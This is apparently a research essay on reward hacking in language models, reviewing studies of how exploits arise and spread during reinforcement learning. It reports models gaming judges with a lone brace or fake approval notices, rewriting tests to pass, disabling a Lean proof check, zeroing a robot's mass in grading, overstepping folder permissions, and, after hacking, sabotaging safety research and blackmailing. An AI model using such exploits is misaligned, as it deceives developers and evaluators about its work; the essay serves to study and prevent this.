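A further experiment with three of the models supports the idea that discovery is the obstacle. Each model played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games in its context. A model often took several games to open the solution file for the first time, but after that it nearly always did so again. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the change in behavior came from discovering the file.

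Results on both benchmarks suggest that the optimists' second premise, that honest work is simpler than exploits, depends on the task. It may hold for a three-disk puzzle but not for a seven-disk one, where getting to the solution file still takes only a command or two. If so, any protection from simplicity bias should weaken as people give assistants harder work. Harder tasks would also increase exposure to exploits, because models try to cheat on them more often, and would produce fewer honest successes.

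### The missing combination

The training experiments fill only the top row of the table that crosses simplicity with sampling:

| | The policy samples the exploit often | The policy rarely or never samples it |
|---|---|---|
| **The exploit is simpler than the honest solution** | Leaked answers with zero to three steps of arithmetic: the exploit took over every time. | CHERRL's warm closing on instruction tasks and, probably, its layout on health questions: the exploit never took over. |
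| **The exploit is more complex than the honest solution** | No experiment. | No experiment. |

The six CHERRL settings with hacking also belong in the top row, though some of the features may have started on the right and moved left as training made them more common. Even the layout, the hardest of the four, is surely easier than giving good medical advice.

None of the four studies trains a model on an exploit that is more complex than the honest solution but that the policy still samples often. Training on such an exploit would best distinguish the two explanations.

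Roth and colleagues' encrypted file comes closest to an exploit that is harder than the honest task. To use it, a model has to find the file and its key in a crowded set of folders, then decrypt the answer. That is arguably more work than playing Wordle with six guesses, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it used a file decrypted in one game to play the next. But the researchers tested models that were already trained, so it is unknown whether training would have reinforced this behavior.

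A training run on the easy version of the game could test this if the policy began by trying the file in a fair share of its games. Researchers would probably have to seed that behaviour first. Using the file would also have to win only slightly more often than honest guessing, to keep the rewards nearly equal.

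## Experiments that make a known exploit more frequent

Researchers can seed an exploit by adding examples of it to the data that a policy imitates before reinforcement learning. The policy then produces the exploit more often, but the exploit is no simpler and earns the same reward. This lets researchers test whether frequency alone determines which exploits a policy learns.

### Fourteen patterns at three doses

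Lyu and colleagues used this method in their experiment with language-model judges, described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers. The 14 patterns of degenerate answer included the lone opening brace, the word "True", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve.

Before seeding, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted one of the patterns. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the policy's correct answers, replaced some with answers that fitted the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so each pattern appeared at each percentage once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

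They then measured each pattern's propensity by sampling the seeded policy, and its acceptance rate by submitting it to the judge as the answer to 471 problems. From these they calculated the exposure, which they give per training step:

exposure = propensity × acceptance rate × answers per step

If 2% of the policy's answers contain the exploit, the judge accepts 60% of those, and each step has 256 answers, the exposure is about 3 rewarded exploits per step (0.02 × 0.6 × 256).

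The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Before seeding, the policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. The researchers dated a pattern's onset to the first of two consecutive checks in which its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

| Policy | Judges | Problems | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
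|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Four core judges | Hard | 12 | 7 |
| Seeded | Four core judges | Easy | 12 | 0 |
| Seeded | Three further judges | Hard | 9 | 5 |
| Not seeded | One core judge | Hard | 3 | 0 |

### Which pattern the policy exploited

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In the seeded runs on hard problems, it exploited a pattern in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the other 8.

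Higher exposure also brought an earlier onset. The researchers' fit is close to

onset step ≈ 280 / exposure

so an exposure of 3 gives an onset around step 90, and an exposure of 1 gives one near the end of the run. This makes sense if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits before one takes over. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. The fit applies to one training recipe. In *SimHack*, which varied the recipe, the starting rate did not fix the onset.

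Even if a judge had accepted all 14 patterns every time, the unseeded policy's exposure would have been below 0.03. At that level, the formula gives an onset around step 10,000. This is a very long extrapolation, and a pattern might disappear before then, but it shows why 300 steps without an exploit are weak evidence about a much longer run.

Six further runs tested whether both parts of exposure matter: how often the policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. The researchers seeded only two patterns per run, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and recorded their predictions before training. In two of the runs, the policy wrote the brace in about 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in about 0.6%, while the judge accepted the brace 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. This gave the brace about three times the exposure. As predicted, the policy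 began exploiting the brace in both runs, at step 40. The predictions for the other four runs were also correct.

By step 300, however, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace in both runs, even though the brace is simpler, being a single character. Once most of the policy's answers were braces, a pattern that the judge accepted more often could start to replace them. So exposure determined which exploit came first, but the one that lasted was the one the judge accepted more often.

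These results support unreachability. The brace was just as simple in the unseeded runs, but the policy did not exploit it there. With the same judge and problems, all three seeded runs developed an exploit and none of the three unseeded runs did. Seeding made the exploits more frequent without making them simpler, which moved them from the top right to the top left of the table of simplicity against sampling, and they began to dominate. Calling the patterns simpler because fine-tuning made them frequent would be an instance of what Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity".

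The most direct test of seeding frequency is less conclusive. With the core judges, the policy exploited none of 112 patterns seeded at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%. This trend is just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056), and all nine cases come from only four patterns.

The experiment also used only one small policy, and its detectors covered only the 14 known patterns, so a larger model might find others. In the main runs, the seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which may have taught the policy a more general tendency not to answer. The six runs with two patterns reduce this concern. Every run drew 256 answers per step, so we can't tell whether the threshold is a number of rewarded exploits per step (about 2) or a share of the answers (0.75%). I would guess the share, because the algorithm averages its updates over the answers. If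 so, sampling more answers per step would not make an exploit take over in fewer steps.

### Why no exploit spread on easy problems

The results on easy problems give the optimists some support. The policy developed no exploit in any of those 12 runs, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the threshold. Seven of the matching runs on hard problems did develop one. This suggests that a policy that can usually do the task may not adopt an exploit even when it is frequent and rewarded.

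The explanation comes from the way GRPO turns rewards into updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, gives each answer an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge gives 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share q of the group. The mean is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the advantages are

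- accepted answer: √((1 − q)/q)
- rejected answer: −√(q/(1 − q))

| Accepted answers in a group of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculated that an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because 9.4 divided by 2.6 is 3.6, which is still well above the threshold.

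The rest comes from the exploits that the judge rejects, which cost more on easy problems. If the judge accepts an exploit with probability a, and the exploit is too rare to affect q, its average advantage is

a√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − a)√(q/(1 − q)) = (a − q)/√(q(1 − q))

Training makes an exploit more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. If q is the rate at which the judge accepts the policy's answers, an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of 1.0 when q is 20%, but −0.1 when q is 65%. Training therefore makes the same exploit more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones. Average advantage multiplied by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns a little better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

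This protection remains without the division by the standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove the division, arguing that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. The average advantage is then a − q, which has the same sign as before.

Simplicity has no direct part in any of this. The formula contains only how often the judge accepts the exploit and how often it accepts other answers. Honest solutions hold their ground on easy problems because the policy already writes them often and the judge accepts them. Simplicity may matter indirectly, since a problem can be easy for a model because its solution is simple. But if simplicity means brevity, the original GRPO favours the exploit. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, which gives short accepted answers larger updates than long ones. A lone brace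 would benefit from this more than a page of correct algebra. (Lyu and colleagues used a version without this feature.)

If the judge accepted an exploit 90% of the time, the exploit would still have an average advantage of about 0.5 on the easy problems, so it should eventually spread there despite the protection. The easy and hard problems also came partly from different sources, which might explain some of the gap between them.

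Developers can't rely on easy problems anyway, because a policy learns little from them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it is largest when half the answers are right. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, then in about 66% of its groups of eight, every answer will get the same reward and the policy will learn nothing.

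At the other extreme, a policy that never solves a problem can earn reward on it only through an exploit, and a single accepted exploit then receives the largest advantage in the table. Exploits therefore have the greatest advantage on the tasks that developers most want a model to learn. This also fits Wu and Tang's finding that their stronger model kept writing honest programs on easier problems but not on harder ones.

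### The verifier that was more accurate

Lyu and colleagues designed their experiment partly to explain a puzzling earlier result. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters on maths problems. Rules checked each answer against the reference, and a language model, the verifier, rechecked the answers they rejected. The researchers fine-tuned the verifier to make it more accurate. On a test of answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its approvals were right, up from 68%.

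The policy trained with the improved verifier learned to exploit it, but the one trained with the original verifier did not. After about 450 training iterations with the improved verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Before this, its best average on six maths tests was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original verifier and 55.0 for one trained with the rules alone.

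The original verifier had flaws too. It accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the improved one, and 21% of gibberish answers, compared with 11%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit these flaws, but even a weak policy can write a brace. Lyu and colleagues offer a better explanation, because they tested the exact strings that a policy might write instead of averaging over similar ones. The improved verifier accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. When they trained the same seeded policies against both verifiers on hard problems, the policy exploited the improved one in all three runs. It exploited the original in one run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

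Huang's policy also found the brace without seeding. Its training used 8,192 answers per iteration, so it had produced about 3.7 million by iteration 450. This is 48 times as many as in one of Lyu's runs, where the unseeded policy never adopted the brace. The two policies differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast from unreachability.

A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. Across Lyu's core runs, accuracy was a worse predictor of exploitation than guessing. This is extremal Goodhart again, since researchers measure accuracy only on ordinary answers. The type of verifier mattered more. xVerify, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted hardly any of the patterns, and no policy exploited it in either study. So exploits can also be rare because the scorer has few flaws that a policy can reach, regardless of how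 simple honesty is.

### A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data

The seeding in *Countdown-Code* was accidental. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives and returns two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, so it can also pass by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers collected 16,000 demonstration solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, usually after o4-mini failed to find a real solution.

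Without these demonstrations, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on them, several models that had stayed honest began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from cheating on almost no problems to cheating on 96% of them. When the researchers removed the cheating examples, of which there were fewer than 200, and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

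This is roughly what Lyu and colleagues' threshold would predict. The training used 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. If the model initially cheated at the rate shown in its demonstrations, each step would contain about three successful exploits.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, however, and Llama-3.2-3B did so less than 20% of the time. To test whether a higher share of cheating examples would change this, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models generally started cheating sooner when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B now cheated about 80% of the time with all three sets, so its earlier low rate did not reflect a stable tendency to work honestly. The 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original data, which suggests that their share matters more than their number. The researchers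 did not report results for Llama-3.1-8B with a higher share, so we don't know why it rarely cheated.

The demonstrations may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test to return "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without demonstrations, always changed the target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause of the difference.

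The cheating also spread to HumanEval, the separate coding test. The researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest, then had another language model judge which solutions had cheated among those that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning, so its final rate of 17% came almost entirely from reinforcement learning. On a harder set of problems, the rates after training were between 10% and 14%.

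On HumanEval, the models typically wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. *Countdown-Code* concludes that they had learned a disposition to exploit the proxy reward rather than a single technique. If that is right, rewarding one exploit can lead a model to find another, which an estimate of exposure made before training would miss. But the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt, with the same two files and a reminder that only the test counted, so the models may have generalized less than the result suggests.

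All the exploits in these studies are simple. Writing a fixed string or replacing a test with one that always passes takes less work than solving the problem, so every result belongs in the top row of the table. Seeding a convoluted exploit would be harder, because demonstrations may lead a model to attempt it without giving it the skill to succeed. Suppose a model attempts a ten-step exploit in 4% of its answers and the scorer accepts every success. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, 256 answers would contain about 3.6 successes, enough to exceed Lyu's threshold. If it gets each step right half the time, they would contain about 0.01, which is less than the unseeded policy's highest possible exposure to the simple patterns.

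## Models trained on easier exploits or told about their reward model

Training on easier exploits might teach a model the skills to complete a convoluted one, and knowing how its reward model works might help it find one. Experiments that test these effects change the model but not the flaw in the reward, so if exploitation rises, it cannot be because the exploit became shorter or easier to carry out.

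### From flattery to the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that gave them more and more scope to game the reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that in environments held out from training, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to, though less than 1% of the time. Neither retraining the models on behaviour that didn't game the reward nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

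Optimists can say that even models deliberately trained to game rewards left the reward function alone more than 99% of the time. Sceptics can answer that a tampering rate below 1% may still be enough for reward to reinforce the behaviour. At one in 200, a run the size of Lyu and colleagues' would contain 384 cases of tampering, which is within the range of how many rewards their policy earned from a pattern before that pattern became dominant. This comparison is rough because the two experiments are very different.

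The low rate doesn't favour either explanation, because the models earned nothing for tampering in the held-out environments. Further training that rewarded tampering could fill the empty bottom-left cell of the table, if tampering took more work than the honest task and earned only slightly more reward.

Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies for how well each measured what it claimed to, how fully it covered the subject and how far its results would generalize. They advise caution about this study on all three counts. Their main reservation is that the series of environments was artificial and might not arise in ordinary training. They think the rate was low because spontaneous generalization is rare, not because the model lacked the ability.

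### Does practice carry over?

Later experiments have tested smaller steps from one exploit to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to exploit a reward model on one kind of task, then tested them on others. Training a model in sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed programming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%, although it had not been rewarded for gaming them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the programming task itself raised the rate to between 55% and 61%, depending on the model.

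This supports the idea that one exploit can prepare a model for another, but some features of the experiment complicate the comparison with Denison's. The policy also earned reward for evading a detector, so it practised concealment as well as flattery. The effect also ran in the other direction, with practice in gaming tests raising sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. If the easier exploit taught skills that the harder one needs, we would expect practice in flattery to increase test gaming, but not necessarily the reverse. A general readiness to exploit the scorer would explain both effects. The programming exploits were also simple, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

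Ordinary training may provide similar practice by accident. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models with versions given further reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings outside that training. In one setting, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty, and the automatic check covered only the format of the answers. A model gamed the check if it invented a summary for the empty file without mentioning that the file was empty.

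The further training raised the average rate of gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the models' heavy training on code and mathematics. Habit explains only part of the rise, though. Increased skill must also have contributed, because some of the earlier versions made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat.

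### A bonus for German

An early experiment, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023), tested whether a model could learn a behavior from descriptions of it. Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that replied in German. A control model had the same training without the Pangolin descriptions, which made up less than a tenth of the data. Neither model saw an example of Pangolin answering in German.

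The researchers then gave both models the same reinforcement learning. A prompt in English asked Pangolin for a film review, and the reward was

sentiment score (0 to 1) + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, otherwise 0)

The control model wrote more and more positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. It never found the bonus for German. The informed model answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. These are averages over 50 runs. After this training, the informed model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it no longer depended on the description that had led it to the exploit.

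This is good evidence for unreachability. The control model could presumably write some German, and the reward for doing so was about ten times what it was getting, but it didn't. The descriptions worked like the seeding in the previous section, except that the model read about the behaviour instead of seeing it demonstrated.

Optimists could object that the descriptions made the exploit simpler for this model, because its weights already linked Pangolin with German and training only had to strengthen that link. That is a reasonable use of "simpler", but it makes the protection that simplicity bias gives depend on what the model has read. A model whose training data described its own scorer would have less protection.

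The descriptions were about a chatbot's behaviour and didn't mention a scorer, and answering in German takes a single step. Other results from the same work suggest that using knowledge for a longer exploit is harder. Models acted on a description only after seeing it in many different phrasings, and even then the largest version of GPT-3 performed the described tasks only 17% of the time. When the models had to combine facts from two documents, the best score was 9%. However, the models answered without written reasoning, and larger models did better on the single-document tasks.

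### Fifty-two biases, five of them held out

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim so that four teams of auditors could try to discover it. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and medical answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. They then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so. The model also exploited biases that this second stage had left out.

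In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on Anthropic's behalf and released the model and its training data. They used the same documents but replaced the second stage with DPO. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. A language model counted the biases each answer exploited, and the preference pairs favored the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.

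The researchers trained the model on 46 biases and held out five others. They removed every example in which their classifier found that one of these five applied or could have applied. They then wrote 100 test prompts for each held-out bias and for five of the trained ones, choosing requests where the exploit would be plainly out of place. For the chocolate bias, a suitable prompt would be a request for a French onion soup recipe.

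DPO made the model exploit both sets of biases substantially more often than reading the documents alone did. Simply imitating the high-scoring answers raised exploitation of the practised biases but lowered exploitation of the held-out ones below its level after the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which an answer could have used a held-out bias but didn't. Imitation would teach the model not to use the bias in such cases, while DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, neither of which used it.

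The held-out biases are the important part of this result because the model received no reward for exploiting them. It had learned about them from the documents, and practice exploiting other biases made it more likely to use that information. Lyu's measure of exposure would not have predicted this, since it counts only exploits that earn reward.

Optimists find the same pattern reassuring in InstructGPT. This model's training examples fit both 46 separate habits and a single rule, roughly "do what reward models like", and the model behaved more as if it had learned the rule. If simplicity bias explains why InstructGPT followed instructions in French, it can equally explain why this model exploited biases it had never practised. Sheshadri and colleagues found some internal evidence of a common rule. One feature of the model's activations responded when the model quoted a country's population,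 added needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also when it read the documents about biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not specific to reward models.

A further test measured whether the models were more likely to satisfy a preference if it belonged to a reward model. The researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. For the earlier model organism, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, training widened the gap in favour of reward models by 11 percentage points. For the replication's Llama model, the change was small and could be noise. So the Llama model had learned to use what it had read in training, but had hardly learned to seek out new information about its scorer.

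### Beliefs about the grader

In these experiments, the researchers gave models both knowledge about their reward model and the habit of acting on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) supplied only the knowledge and tested whether models had picked up the habit during ordinary reinforcement learning. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

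They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how an AI behaved. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

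| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The researchers also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in training. The models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or European law as training went on. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that the increase arose only because later models were better at absorbing documents.

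Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models on programming tasks where they learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

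These results favour Christiano's side of his disagreement with Turner, since the o3 run seems to have moved the model towards doing whatever it expects to be rewarded. But a model can respond to beliefs about the grader without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and fine-tuning method many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that the fine-tuning could have changed the models in unintended ways.

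A model can also learn about its scorer without reading documents that describe it. Beigi and colleagues showed their 14-billion-parameter model only the programming problems, never the tests or their loopholes. In one example, at step 40 the model submitted an object defined to equal anything it is compared with, and believed that this solved the problem. By step 140 it recognized that the object did not solve the problem, but expected the tests to accept it. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the model moved to those that still worked. When they suppressed the internal directions associated with this understanding, hacking fell and the model kept most of its coding ability. In this case the model first earned reward from the exploit by accident and understood it later, so knowledge probably helped more to sustain the exploit than to discover it.

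### What a natural version would need

Researchers built most of these models to show the effect. Denison's environments invited more and more gaming, the bonus for German was ten times the ordinary reward, and a model instructed to exploit the biases wrote most of the answers in Sheshadri's comparisons. These experiments show that practice and knowledge can lead to exploits, but Uuk and colleagues say the key uncertainty is whether models would behave this way without such setups.

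A natural version of this experiment would use a flaw that nobody planted, in a reward that a developer uses. The model would learn about the flaw from ordinary text or from its own training. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same skills and reward, but remove writing about reward models and exploits from one copy's data. If only the informed copy began to exploit the reward, the difference would come from that knowledge. To test the effect of practice, researchers could repair the easy loopholes for one copy from the start and leave them open for the other.

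The exploit would also have to take several steps, since every exploit in this section except the tampering is simple. The o3 models, for example, broke their promise with a single call to a forbidden tool. The researchers would have to reward the exploit when it occurred and record how often the policy tried it. Otherwise, a low rate would be as ambiguous as Denison's. Anthropic's study of production coding tasks comes closer to such a test because it uses real training environments, but it also gives the model documents about exploits.

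## Cheating in coding and agent tasks, 2025 and 2026

Convoluted exploits have been rare in assistants that write one answer at a time, but those assistants had no files or tests to tamper with. Developers now also train models on long programming tasks, where a model runs commands, edits files and is rewarded for passing automated tests. If earlier models avoided convoluted exploits only because they had no opportunity to use them, such exploits should be appearing in these tasks.

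### Cheating in METR's evaluations

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported cheating in a June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), METR described models that found leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copied the grader's answers. These exploits are simple because the model only has to find and copy an answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how often frontier models cheat.

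In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it counted the runs in which it caught the model cheating (METR, 2026). Time horizon, one of METR's main measurements, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
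|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the runs with cheating left it no data for several of the long tasks, so it must have caught the model cheating in every run of those tasks. This fits the results of Thaman and of Roth and colleagues, whose agents cheated more on harder work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that prompts and task wording also affect such rates.

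In one of METR's examples, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which is again a fairly simple exploit. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This is closer to a convoluted exploit, because the model has to make a submission to get information and then use that information later.

### A collection in which 69% of runs cheated

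Zheng, Di and colleagues (*BenchShield*, 2026) collected 456 records of agents working on three public benchmarks and judged that 314 of them (69%) contained reward hacking.

| Benchmark | Public runs | Runs in the collection | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | – | 383 | 252 |

The 69% does not measure how often models cheat in ordinary runs, although the researchers present it as confirming the scale of the problem. They kept only records with complete files and labels that contributors had proposed for three annotators to review, and they included exploits that people had deliberately elicited. The 62 cases from SkillsBench and ClawsBench make up 0.2% of the public runs on those benchmarks, but the annotators did not review the other runs, so the collection is compatible with a true rate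 of either 1% or 50%.

The collection is better evidence of what agents can do. One task required a proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, or core program, checks proofs. The agent switched off the kernel's check from within its submission, entered an invalid proof and received full marks. Another task was to write a program that plans movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The agent's program contained a function that would rewrite the robot's description during grading to give the robot almost no mass, so that nearly any movement would satisfy the simulated physics. The agent later revised the program to make sure this function could find the robot's file.

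A third agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The program stored the visible examples and, for anything else, looked for the expected verdict in the running code that had called it. This exploit and the robot exploit both required specific knowledge of the scorer, so they are convoluted by the definition used here. Zheng and colleagues found 419 separate exploits in the 314 runs, and 106 of those exploits started from one kind of weakness and reached the score through another. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work.

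Agents can now carry out convoluted exploits, at least occasionally, but these exploits were probably still easier than the honest work. Removing a robot's mass, for example, takes less effort than planning movements that obey physics. The examples therefore belong in the top row of the table that crosses simplicity with sampling, and they don't show a model choosing an exploit harder than the task. The optimists' second premise still gets weaker as jobs get harder, because even a long exploit can be simpler than a very long piece of honest work.

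In one possible exception, an agent working on a puzzle from the game Civilization VI discovered that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password. After a test with a throwaway file, the agent used the service to put an answer in a folder where it had no permission to write. This took considerable effort, and the run scored zero because the grader rejected the file. However, the task required the answer to be in that folder, so the agent may have been trying to deliver its work.

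### Searching for answers that were not there

Gui tested whether models look for leaked answers even when there are none. The 20 tasks were problems that developers had long since fixed in three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui removed the fixes from the project history, blocked the network and let the models only read files and propose a plan. Nine models attempted each task three times.

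Nearly all the models searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks and after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked for later versions in the project history, then in the deleted material that Git keeps, and finally across the whole disk. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the project's stored files. It searched those files, tried the network and looked for a second copy of Linux. It found nothing and went with its own plan.

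The models differed a great deal. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing suspicious apart from querying installed packages in a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Across all 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 also did nothing suspicious apart from querying installed packages. However, the definition of cheating is so broad that listing installed libraries counts as the most serious kind, although an honest engineer might do it too.

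These searches took many steps, but they are easier for a policy to reach than a convoluted exploit of the same length. Suppose each of eight steps has a 10% chance of success. An exploit that needs all eight to work succeeds once in 100 million attempts, while a search of eight separate places that needs only one to work succeeds 57% of the time. A training environment with a single leak could therefore often reward this kind of persistence.

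Gui thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since the test itself never rewarded searching, but Gui inferred it from the models' behaviour without examining their training. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay by someone comparatively optimistic about alignment, suggests another cause. Many training environments have no simulated user who would accept "I can't do this" as an answer, so a model that has run out of honest ideas gains nothing by stopping and learns to keep going. The author says there is no direct evidence for this, and accepts that persistent cheating is evidence against AI being easy to steer in general.

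Gui cites audits of other open models in which prompts that named the forbidden channels reduced attempts at shortcuts, but cutting off network access did not stop them.

### From hacked tests to other misconduct

Simple exploits are more worrying because their effects can spread beyond the tasks where models learned them, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The team gave models documents about reward hacking, then trained them on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned, according to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

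Jose and Stastny found a similar effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted at two simple exploits: ending the program before the tests ran, or writing the expected outputs into it. The researchers measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, or when the researchers trained it on a patched version of the problems.

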